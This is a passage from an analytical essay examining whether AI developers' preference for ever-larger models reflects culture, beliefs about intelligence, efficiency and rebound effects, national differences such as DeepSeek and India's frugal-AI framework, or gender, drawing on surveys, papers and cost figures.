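The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Yet both assume that AI is one of the most important technologies in history and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both accept elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs the label covers as if they held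 them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

This matters for step 5, which asks whether the preference is more likely if the group has the culture than if it lacks it. If the bundle includes both the people most eager to train larger models and the people most eager to ban them, belonging to it does little to predict anyone's view of scale. Brennan adds that the real disagreement is often factual. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it under almost any moral theory.

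In an earlier essay for Truthdig, Torres argued that "doomers" and "accelerationists" share a background despite their quarrel, and that this background is the key to understanding the race to build AGI. Tallinn's investment gives this argument some support, since believing that AI is dangerous can lead people to fund a company they hope will be more careful. The shared background explains why both sides care so much about AGI, but not why developers pursued it with larger models rather than some other method. To choose larger models, they needed evidence that scale worked.

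### Cult, salvation or sales pitch

Other critics describe the pursuit of AGI as a religion. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, Hao says that "quasi-religious movements" have developed in Silicon Valley. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker attacks what he calls the ideology of technological salvation. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell's (2025) review of the book, compares believers in AGI to the alchemists who persuaded the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II to pay for their search for the Philosopher's Stone.

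Becker begins with Yudkowsky's own words about "perfect health, immortality" and mansions with robotic servants for everyone, so his account of the belief does not depend on hearsay. The comparison with alchemy is fair for promises of immortality, which nobody has come close to keeping. It fits language models badly, because they have kept improving on tests that outsiders can check, and steady progress of that kind justifies funding.

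Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, goes further and calls the industry's leaders a cult. She opens with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 with a pitch that relied heavily on the coming of AGI or superintelligence. She calls this hype but thinks there are sincere beliefs behind it, including the hope of uploading human minds and merging them with machines. She admits that until 2025 she found such ideas too outlandish to debate.

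Much of her evidence concerns Musk's wealth and politics, which have no clear connection to the size of his company's models. A sales pitch is also poor evidence of belief, since a company has reason to promise AGI to investors whether or not its leaders expect it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* takes the more sceptical view that companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

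Altman seems to have thought about religion in these practical terms. In a 2013 blog post, which Hao discusses in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he repeated a saying that the most successful people build religions, and added that the best way to do so seemed to be to build a company. This reads more like a remark about business strategy than a sign of religious fervour, which is how critics cite it.

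Sincere belief would be evidence of culture, while marketing would be evidence of interests. Both can exist in one company, as Hao's portraits of Sutskever and Altman suggest. Private messages, and decisions that require the believer to give something up, are more reliable signs of sincerity than a prospectus.

### One intelligence or many

A less dramatic belief, about what intelligence is, may matter more to researchers. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish two views. Realists think intelligence is a single general capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each suited to particular circumstances, and that ranking them on one scale makes no sense. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking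 the distance and direction it has walked, which works well on open ground but would work badly in a forest.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the realist view a mathematical form in 2007. They defined a system's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

intelligence = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

Each V is how well the system does in one environment, and each w is the weight given to that environment. Suppose system X scores 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at conversation, while system Y scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights of 0.5, X is more intelligent, at 0.60 to 0.55. If conversation has a weight of 0.7 and chess 0.3, Y is more intelligent, at 0.57 to 0.48. Legg and Hutter proposed a rule that gives simpler environments more weight. A pluralist would answer that no rule is correct, because the environments are not comparable.

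According to Oldenburg and colleagues, these views lead researchers to interpret the same scaling laws in opposite ways. Realists see steady improvement across many tasks as progress towards general intelligence, and failures as engineering problems that more data or a larger model might solve. Pluralists see a system getting better at the tests its makers chose, and take its failures as signs that it works quite differently from a human mind. Realists therefore have a reason to build one large general model, and pluralists to build many specialised ones.

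Their main example is less convincing than it looks, because the two papers it contrasts were not interpreting the same results. In a 2023 paper, Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The other paper, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted a comparison between early AI successes and a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon, but it was written in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out.

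A better example is the dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. Some researchers took these jumps as real leaps in reasoning, while others argued the scoring produced them. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as it grows. Its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden leap. Researchers can check this explanation by scoring each digit separately, so at least part of the disagreement was about evidence rather than philosophy.

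Inferring culture from this distinction also risks circular reasoning. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers seldom state their view of intelligence, and so infer it from the researchers' methods and interpretations. One of their signs of realism is a preference for unified, general-purpose models. A critic who classifies developers as realists because they build such models cannot then use realism to explain why they build them. Developers may also build them without being realists. A company might doubt that intelligence is one thing and still find a single large model the most convenient way to sell translation, programming and customer service together.

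Legg's belief is on record independently of the models. He published the definition with Hutter three years before he co-founded DeepMind, whose stated aim was general intelligence. Yet the belief did not lead directly to large models. In 2015 DeepMind demonstrated generality with a single design that could learn to play 49 Atari video games, trained separately on each one. The network had fewer than two million parameters.

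## Two meanings of efficiency

AI researchers can praise efficiency and still prize scale, because they can use a more efficient method either to get the same result with fewer resources or to build a bigger model. Some critics of the field regard efficiency as one of the values that keep powerful companies ahead, while others see it as the remedy for excessive scale.

### Efficiency as room to grow

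Birhane and colleagues take the more suspicious view. Of the 100 influential papers whose sentences they labelled, 84 praised efficiency, but only 15% of those (about 13) praised needing few resources. Many authors showed that efficiency let them scale up, but none gave evidence that it could help people with few resources, reduce carbon emissions, or reduce the amount of hardware and data AI uses.

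One of the sentences they quote describes IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind system that trains programs to play video games. Many copies of a program play at once and send their experience to a central learner. Its developers wrote that IMPALA uses resources more efficiently on a single machine, and also "scales to thousands of machines without sacrificing data efficiency or resource utilisation". A student with one computer could use the first advantage to finish an experiment sooner, but the second is useful only to someone with thousands of machines.

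IMPALA fits their interpretation unusually well. They print ten randomly chosen sentences about efficiency, and besides IMPALA's, only one mentions large scale, a dataset with more than 100 million film ratings. In another, a vision model has 8.4 times fewer parameters than its rival. Most of the rest don't explain what the saving is for. The gap between 84% and 15% also depends on the labels, because an author who praises a method's speed has usually reduced the computer time it needs without calling frugality a virtue. The count is good evidence that authors seldom present frugality as a goal, but weaker evidence that most of them had growth in mind.

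Birhane and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead define efficiency by how accessible it makes a technology. Other critics had already proposed something similar.

### Green AI

In 2019 a team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, made the case for efficiency as a cure. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the name "Red AI" to research that buys better results with massive amounts of compute. "Green AI" is research that produces new results without raising the computational cost, and ideally while lowering it. They summarised the cost of a result, R, in a formula:

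Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

- E is the cost of processing one example.
- D is the number of examples in the training data.
- H is the number of experiments that researchers run while developing the model.

Because these quantities multiply, halving all three cuts the total computation to an eighth. Developers can also easily reduce one while increasing another. A model that needs little computation to run on a phone has a low E, but its designers may have tried thousands of versions before settling on it. In one automated search for a better design, Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks.

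Schwartz and colleagues wanted authors to report the number of basic arithmetic operations behind each result. They preferred this measure because carbon emissions depend on the local power grid, running time depends on the hardware, and parameter counts are a poor guide to computation. Readers could then judge whether an improvement justified the extra computation. For example, ResNeXt, a vision network, needed almost 35% more operations than its predecessor, ResNet, for a gain of 0.5% in accuracy.

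They also asked reviewers to give credit for efficiency, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They didn't want to ban expensive research, and their own institute had recently spent an estimated $25,000 training a language model called Grover.

To find out what researchers were aiming for, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from a language conference (ACL), a vision conference (CVPR) and NeurIPS, and noted what each paper presented as its main contribution. A paper could count under both headings:

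| Conference | Accuracy or a related measure | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 90% | 10% |
| CVPR 2019 | 75% | 20% |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 80% | 55% |

The NeurIPS figure for efficiency is high because many NeurIPS papers contain mathematical results on how quickly a method learns. All three figures are still well below Birhane and colleagues' 84%, which includes papers with a single sentence about speed, whereas Schwartz and colleagues counted a paper only if efficiency was a main contribution. Together, the studies suggest that researchers often praise efficiency but less often make it their aim. Schwartz and colleagues' sample is small, though, with perhaps 20 papers per conference, so the 10% for ACL may be only two papers.

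Since then, the field has done more to encourage reporting than to reward efficiency. The NeurIPS checklist asks authors whether they have stated how much compute they used, though they may answer "no". A NeurIPS 2020 contest to translate plain English into computer commands did give a prize for energy efficiency, but only the five most accurate entries could win it, according to *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021). At a 2025 summit in Paris, 37 AI companies and a group of countries formed a coalition to develop standards for reporting energy use. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* criticizes such commitments for still being voluntary.

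### Preaching and practising

Researchers who work on saving resources don't always measure what they save. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, looked at ten papers on methods for choosing a small, representative part of a dataset to train on. Eight cited computational efficiency as a motive, and three cited energy. Six reported the time saved, but only one gave energy measurements, although free software makes these fairly easy to obtain. Wilson and colleagues don't name the papers in print because they want to criticise a habit rather than individuals, so readers can't easily check the sample.

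Their main example is the most widely used version of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. They estimate that researchers trained about 46,000 models on it from scratch between 2017 and 2025. At 0.394 kilowatt-hours per pass through the images and 300 passes per model, the training used about 5.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity and emitted roughly 2,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 514 people emit in a year. The 300 passes are an assumption, and with 100 the totals would be a third as large.

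Published experiments suggest that researchers could have left out 25–30% of ImageNet's images without losing accuracy. If energy use fell in proportion, omitting a quarter would have saved about 1.4 gigawatt-hours, minus the energy spent choosing which images to keep. A preference for the full dataset is therefore hard to justify by accuracy alone, but training on all of it has the practical benefit of making results comparable with everyone else's.

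Estimated emissions from training Grok 4 were about 30 times those from all 46,000 ImageNet models, so better habits among academics would make little difference to the industry's total emissions. That total depends much more on what the biggest developers do when computation becomes cheaper.

### When savings increase use

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's total use of coal, because they made coal power cheaper and people found new uses for it. This is called the rebound effect, or Jevons paradox. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: an improvement in efficiency, and elastic demand, meaning that people buy considerably more when the price falls.

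Suppose that a company pays 13 cents for each task an AI system completes, and the cost then falls to one cent:

| | Tasks per month | Cost per task | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 13 cents | $130,000 |
| After, if use rises 5-fold | 5 million | 1 cent | $50,000 |
| After, if use rises 20-fold | 20 million | 1 cent | $200,000 |

Spending stays the same if use rises 13-fold. It falls by more than half if use rises 5-fold, and increases by about half if use rises 20-fold.

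Energy use does not necessarily change in line with spending, because prices can also fall when chips get cheaper or AI companies accept smaller profits. If the energy used per task fell only 4-fold, running 20 times as many tasks would increase total energy use 5-fold.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that AI already shows this pattern. AI chips have become more efficient, yet Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023. Data centres also waste less electricity on cooling and other overheads than they used to, but their total energy use has grown. They also describe indirect rebounds, such as when Apple gave owners of older phones a reason to replace them by releasing AI features that ran only on its newest iPhones. They criticise a 2022 forecast by Google researchers that the carbon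 footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink" as hardware and methods improved.

Efficiency and consumption rose together in these figures, but that doesn't establish that one caused the other. ChatGPT had made AI far more popular by 2024, so Nvidia would probably have sold more chips that year even without any gain in efficiency. Luccioni and colleagues also acknowledge that similar alarms about the internet's energy use in the early 2000s proved wrong. In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the work done by the world's data centres had grown 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use had grown by only about 6%. Whether greater efficiency leads to a large rise in total use depends on how strongly demand responds.

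People who worry about the environmental impact of computing also often overlook the rebound effect. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026) reviews a series of workshops on computing in a world of limited resources, where many participants question economic growth. About 60% of the papers mention efficiency, but only about 20% also discuss rebound. Because critics of growth use the word "efficiency" in much the same way, it is weaker evidence of the outlook of whoever uses it.

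### Falling prices and rising budgets

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up.

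Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled the advertised prices of 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, they roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens, which outweighed the lower price of each token. The estimates may differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that is good enough, whereas Zhu tracks the wider market. If so, customers could have had the same answers for much less money, but many chose models that do more computation per answer, which is a rebound within a single task.

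Budgets have grown in the meantime. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, though not all of this is for AI.

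These totals show that efficiency has not reduced the industry's overall spending. They can't show how much of the growth is a rebound, because models have also become more capable, and better models would have attracted customers even at the old prices. But cheaper computation must explain some of it. A programmer could not have afforded to run several AI agents all day at 2023 prices.

### Where DeepSeek's savings went

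DeepSeek is a useful case because it published its costs and had an unusual reason to be efficient. US export rules barred the Chinese company from buying Nvidia's best chips, so it trained its V3 model on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Its engineers did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which take up less memory. They also arranged the work so chips could calculate while waiting for data from each other.

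In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Meta had used about 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 had cost another $294,000.

DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it to be the full cost of developing the model. The figure covers one training run and leaves out the H in the Green AI formula. It is still good evidence that a developer could build a strong model with far less compute than its competitors used.

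DeepSeek's later decisions suggest that it was not frugal on principle. In a December 2025 report on V3.2, its researchers wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and that they planned to use more. V4, released in 2026, had 1.6 trillion parameters to V3's 671 billion and was trained on more than twice as much data. Training it took about three times as much computation, counting only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek also kept making long texts more efficient to process. Its engineers evidently valued efficiency, but they used at least some of the savings to train larger models on more data.

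The shortage of chips explains DeepSeek's efficiency better than culture does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Any engineers would have had to economise under the same restrictions. The later growth is harder to attribute to necessity. However, DeepSeek was competing with companies that had bigger models, and its researchers had identified a weakness that they expected more compute to fix.

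American executives also expected savings to lead to growth. In January 2025, as investors worried that DeepSeek's methods would reduce demand for chips, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on social media, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient. His post shows that at least one industry leader welcomed the rebound. But it is better evidence of Microsoft's interests than of what its engineers value, because Nadella had shareholders to reassure and the company rents out computers.

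### Cheaper for whom?

There is a good argument that the rebound effect is good news. At the prices Roodman and Bye give, putting 10,000 science questions to an AI model cost about $3,000 in early 2025 and about $4 in mid-2026. A small charity or a school could not have justified spending $3,000 but could easily pay $4. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics processor are a year or less behind the most advanced models. Masley, in *Jevons’ Paradox*, notes that the rebound effect is often treated as purely negative. In his example, better mileage let most people afford a car, which made total emissions soar but also benefited the new drivers.

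This is a strong reply to the claim that efficiency serves only the powerful, but a weaker one to Birhane and colleagues' further point that efficiency makes it harder to compete with those at the top. Suppose a student has $1,000 for computing and a company has $1 billion. If computation becomes 13 times cheaper, both can do 13 times as much, and the company can still do a million times as much as the student. If the company then quadruples its budget, it can do four million times as much, even though the student can do far more than before. Some methods also save a larger share of the compute in very large training runs than in smaller ones, which would widen the gap further.

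Efficiency can widen access to AI while the same few organizations still control its development. The person with a laptop in Green AI was writing a research paper, and access to a cheap model doesn't enable someone to build one. DeepSeek helped both users and developers by publishing the weights of V3 and R1 along with a detailed account of its methods.

Praise for efficiency alone therefore reveals little about developers. An engineer might value efficiency to save energy, to train a bigger model or to cope with a shortage of chips. Developers' decisions after a saving are more informative, but buying more computers to meet customer demand reveals little about culture, because any business would do the same. The size of the next training run is better evidence because customers don't order it. If a developer kept its training budget flat or cut it after a large saving, that would be good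 evidence of a culture of frugality, especially if its competitors were still expanding.

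## Whether different groups of developers prefer different things

DeepSeek economised because it was short of chips, then used some of the savings to train a larger model. One company's choices can't show whether developers from a different background would have done the same. If the preference for scale comes from one group's culture, groups with other cultures should prefer something else when they have similar money and hardware. Surveys, national comparisons and data on gender each partly test this.

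### What researchers believed about scale

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with a list of contested statements. They also asked each person to guess how many colleagues would agree. Three of the statements bear on scale:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
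|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |

The 30-point gap in the first row was the largest in the survey. Respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues believed scale would be enough, when only about one in six did.

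Part of the gap may come from how people guess. Respondents chose one of five ranges, and someone with no idea would probably choose the middle one, which pulls the average towards 50%. All three guesses in the table are closer to 50% than the true figures are. But this can't explain why respondents underestimated how many of them thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. Half thought so, and the average guess was at least 12 points too low. Choosing the middle range would have moved that guess closer to the true figure, so researchers do seem to have overestimated the support for scale.

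The first statement covers "any important real-world problem" in the field and rules out new techniques, so even a researcher who expected scale to solve nine in ten of these problems would have had to disagree. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. Many researchers evidently thought that scale was useful but that the field relied on it too much.

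The sample was small and uneven. Michael and colleagues invited anyone who had written at least two papers for the main NLP conferences in the previous three years, and about 5% took part (327 of 6,323). Of these, 58% worked in the United States and 3% in China, compared with 35% and 9% of the members of the field's professional association. Only 22%, or about 72 people, worked in industry, and few of them can have built the largest models. The survey may also have missed people who were convinced of the power of scale, joined a company such as OpenAI and stopped writing for these conferences. It is therefore better evidence about the research community around the developers than about the developers themselves.

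The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 53% in North America, but they chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% is a share of only those who answered on AGI. About 55% answered questions on reasoning, 31% on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% on the (chapter) topic *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a third answered on AGI, the 76% would be about 120 people. Respondents also tended to choose topics close to their own work, since 79% of those who answered on reasoning called it relevant to their research.

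Company leaders were much more optimistic. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. This difference may reflect the two groups' interests as well as their cultures. A forecast of AGI helps a company justify its spending on computers, while academics gain if the next advance comes from an idea they can afford to test. The two groups could also agree on the survey question, because a company can doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still find it the surest way to improve a product.

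Both surveys are now old for a fast-moving subject. Michael and colleagues finished theirs five months before ChatGPT was released. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, and that their answers change with how the question is framed. In 2025 a quarter of the experts on one panel gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. The surveys are therefore much better evidence of what researchers believed than of what scale can do.

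More recent research on AI researchers' opinions has focused on other questions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) approached 182 researchers and interviewed 25 about AI systems taking over AI research. Repeating the 2022 questions with more people from the companies that train the largest models would be more useful here.

### Why NLP changed course

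Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Many described other people as valuing scale, but few thought highly of scaling up as a research contribution themselves. A preference like this can persist even if few researchers hold it, as long as each expects reviewers and funders to hold it.

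The interviewees described a cycle in which researchers rush to apply an important paper's method to every available task, then look for flaws and new ideas when the easy results run out. Most considered the rush low-status work. Several put scaling in the same category because it was reliable and, for anyone with the hardware, fairly easy. One called it "actually a bad way to achieve our goals", useful mainly for finding out what is possible. A minority admired scaling because large models had shown surprising new abilities and training them was hard engineering. So both sides admired surprise and difficulty, but they disagreed about how much of either scaling involved. These interviews are some of the best direct evidence about the culture, and they don't suggest a love of size for its own sake.

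The interviewees talked about money and tools when asked how the field had changed. Senior researchers remembered a time when DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded language research without requiring specific results, and people judged a program by whether it did something no machine had done before. One interviewee blamed the change on Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001 and wanted measurements every year. Others named different officials, so these memories don't show precisely who was responsible. Some interviewees missed the freedom to pursue strange ideas, while others thought measurement had rescued the field from elegant methods that didn't work very well.

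Free software narrowed the choice of methods further. Gururaja and colleagues call this a "software lottery", after Hooker's argument about hardware. Researchers had once spent most of their time rewriting other people's programs. Shared toolkits cut a new student's preparation from about six months to a few weeks, but only for the methods the toolkits supported. By 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018. A researcher with an unusual idea had to build the tools alone, and one interviewee thought reviewers punished anyone who tried to break with the dominant approach.

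The interviews also raise a problem for step 4 of the cultural inference, which requires the group's outlook to have caused the preference. One interviewee described linguists who had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Suppose that 50 people in a field like large models and 50 don't, and that the field adopts large models only because they win a contest. If 30 of the people who don't like them then leave, 71% of those remaining will like large models. An observer who arrived at that point might conclude that the field adopted large models because most of its members liked them, although that majority formed only because people left after the adoption.

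Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people who had stayed in the field long enough to publish at least three papers, so they did not hear from the linguists who left. Most interviewees worked at North American universities. The few from large companies had more computing power but still felt they didn't have enough, and one said that machine learning "expands to fit the available compute".

### Model sizes in four parts of the world

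National comparisons bring in developers with different languages, governments and histories. The leading American companies now rarely publish the size of their models, but enough figures are public for a rough comparison:

| Model | Where | Year | Total parameters | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | United States | 2020 | 175 billion | Company |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | China | 2021 | 1.75 trillion | State-backed institute |
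| BLOOM | France, with researchers worldwide | 2022 | 176 billion | Research collaboration using a public supercomputer |
| Llama 3.1-405B | United States | 2024 | 405 billion | Company |
| Kimi K2 | China | 2025 | 1 trillion | Company |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 2025 | 675 billion | Company |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 2026 | 105 billion | Company with government-supported computing |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Company |

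Comparing models by total parameters exaggerates some of the differences between them. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1-405B uses. This design saves computation, so Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips have a practical reason to prefer it.

The preference for large models is not limited to Silicon Valley. When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that the way to AGI was through big models and big computers. Moonshot AI has shown similar confidence, promising predictable returns from more compute. BLOOM's developers had a different aim, which was to give researchers an open model covering 46 languages that they could study, but they also built a model almost exactly the size of GPT-3. They trained it with a French public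 computing grant worth about €3 million.

BLOOM is a partial test of whether companies' interests explain large models. More than a thousand researchers, many of them academics, worked on the project, and they chose to build a large model when they had public computing. The test is only partial because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated the work. BLOOM is also about the same size as GPT-3, which suggests that the researchers were following a target OpenAI had set.

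Developers in different countries could make similar choices for the same technical reason. If larger models work better everywhere, engineers in Beijing and Paris will discover this for themselves. Researchers at Baidu's laboratory in California showed in 2017 that error falls predictably with more data, so their result is not an example of independent discovery in China, even though Baidu is a Chinese company.

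Imitation explains some of the cases better. Wu Dao 2.0 appeared a year after GPT-3 with exactly ten times as many parameters, a round number that looks chosen for comparison. The developers of these models also share much of their training. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French company Mistral, had worked at DeepMind and co-wrote the Chinchilla paper. These cases are no more independent than the physicists around Niels Bohr, whom Forman's critics cited against his account of German culture.

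The explanation could therefore still be a shared professional culture that people join through graduate schools, conferences and jobs, and that has little to do with national culture. The comparison can't test claims about wealth or gender, because the people who build large models are mostly well-paid men in all these places.

Government support is another common cause of the focus on large models. The AI Now Institute describes the US government under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI companies in the race to AGI. The Chinese state backed the institute that built Wu Dao. Officials who fear falling behind a rival country may pay for large models regardless of what engineers prefer.

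Michael and colleagues found that 61% of respondents in the United States thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Respondents who thought so were also less likely to say the field focused too much on scale. Yet Mistral's budget is a better guide to the size of its models than European scepticism is. The company went from a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023 to one with 675 billion parameters two years later, as its funding increased.

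### India's case for frugality

The clearest statement of a different preference comes from India. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) reject "prestige-driven model maximalism". Their white paper is from a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and is not government policy.

In their method, designers decide what a task requires before choosing a model. They first ask whether the task needs AI or whether a form or a simple rule would do. They then state how well the system has to perform, and choose the smallest model that reaches that standard with a safety margin. For example, a service for farmers could use a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to identify a crop disease from soil data, and a small language model to explain the result in Tamil. A single large model could do both jobs, but it would cost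 more to run and be harder to stop from inventing a diagnosis.

Ravindran and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. The first is scarcity. They say that a single advanced Nvidia chip costs up to $40,000, that many rural areas lack reliable internet, and that limited access to computing holds India back more than any lack of ambition. The second is a tradition of frugal engineering with strong Indian roots, in which designers question the requirements themselves before trying to save resources. The difference matters when inferring culture from a preference for small models, because either reason could produce that preference and scarcity alone would be enough to explain it.

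The framework's advice to use fewer chips might not last if chips became cheap. But the framework also proposes a ceiling on each programme's total resources, to prevent a rebound effect. Under it, designers would also ask whether AI is needed, even when it is affordable. A shortage of chips does not explain these proposals, so they are better evidence of an outlook than the preference for small models is.

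The models Indian developers have built so far fit the explanation from scarcity. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, released a model with 2 billion parameters in 2024. After the government gave it access to thousands of advanced chips, it released one with 105 billion in 2026. The government also supports Indian foundation models more generally. So some Indian developers responded to more computing power much as DeepSeek did, and the framework is partly an argument against what other Indians want.

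Frugality also depends on other developers building large models. Ravindran and colleagues recommend training small models on the answers of large ones, but if every country followed the framework, there would be fewer strong models to learn from.

Ravindran and colleagues draw a lesson for frugal research from the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They conclude that dividing a problem into parts can work better than brute force. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. About 100 agents had solved a related problem in 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% as many. But because the smaller group solved a different problem, the comparison does not show that 100 agents could have solved the main one.

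### Gender and research topics

Critics who describe scale as masculine need evidence that compares men and women. *Gender Diversity in AI Research* (Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia, 2019), a report from the British foundation Nesta, inferred authors' gender from their names in a large collection of AI papers and found that only about 14% were women. In the United Kingdom, papers with at least one female author tended to be more applied and more concerned with society, and terms such as "fairness", "health" and "gender" were more typical of them.

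This is evidence that the groups study different topics, but it shows little about scale, because people can study health with a model of any size. Suppose that 60% of papers on computer vision and 20% of papers on health use large models, whether men or women write them. If women divide their papers equally between the two topics, 40% of their papers will use large models. If men write 80% of their papers on vision and the rest on health, 52% of theirs will. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in topics.

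A critic could fairly reply that values influence which topics developers work on. This resembles Dotan and Milli's point that the field chose the tasks on which it compares methods. If more women joined AI and worked on topics that suit small models, the field might use less compute. But researchers would still have to find out why women and men work on different topics. Women might prefer the topics they work on, or find it easier to get jobs and grants in them.

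Another difficulty is that counting papers with at least one woman author favours large teams, which large models usually require. If 14% of authors are women and teams form at random, a paper with two authors has a 26% chance of including a woman, and a paper with ten has a 78% chance. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, for example, would count because several of its 31 authors were women.

Michael and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they asked about opinions. Women were more likely than men to think models need explicit linguistic structure (65% vs. 42%) and to call the carbon footprint of large models a major concern (78% vs. 51%). Respondents who held either view were also more likely to think the field focused too much on scale, so these results partly support the critics.

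However, neither statement about scale appears among the ten strongest correlations between an opinion and a demographic group. The weakest correlation on that list is 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The difference between men and women over linguistic structure also produced a correlation of 0.19, so a gap of about 20 points on scale could have missed the list, but a much larger one is unlikely. Other opinions predicted views on scale better than demographic groups did, with a correlation of 0.43 between thinking that the field focuses too much on scale and thinking that private firms have too much influence.

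The survey also recorded respondents' country, their type of employer and whether they belonged to an under-represented minority. It didn't record income, so it can't be used to test the claim that wealthy people favour scale.

### The same test for the critics

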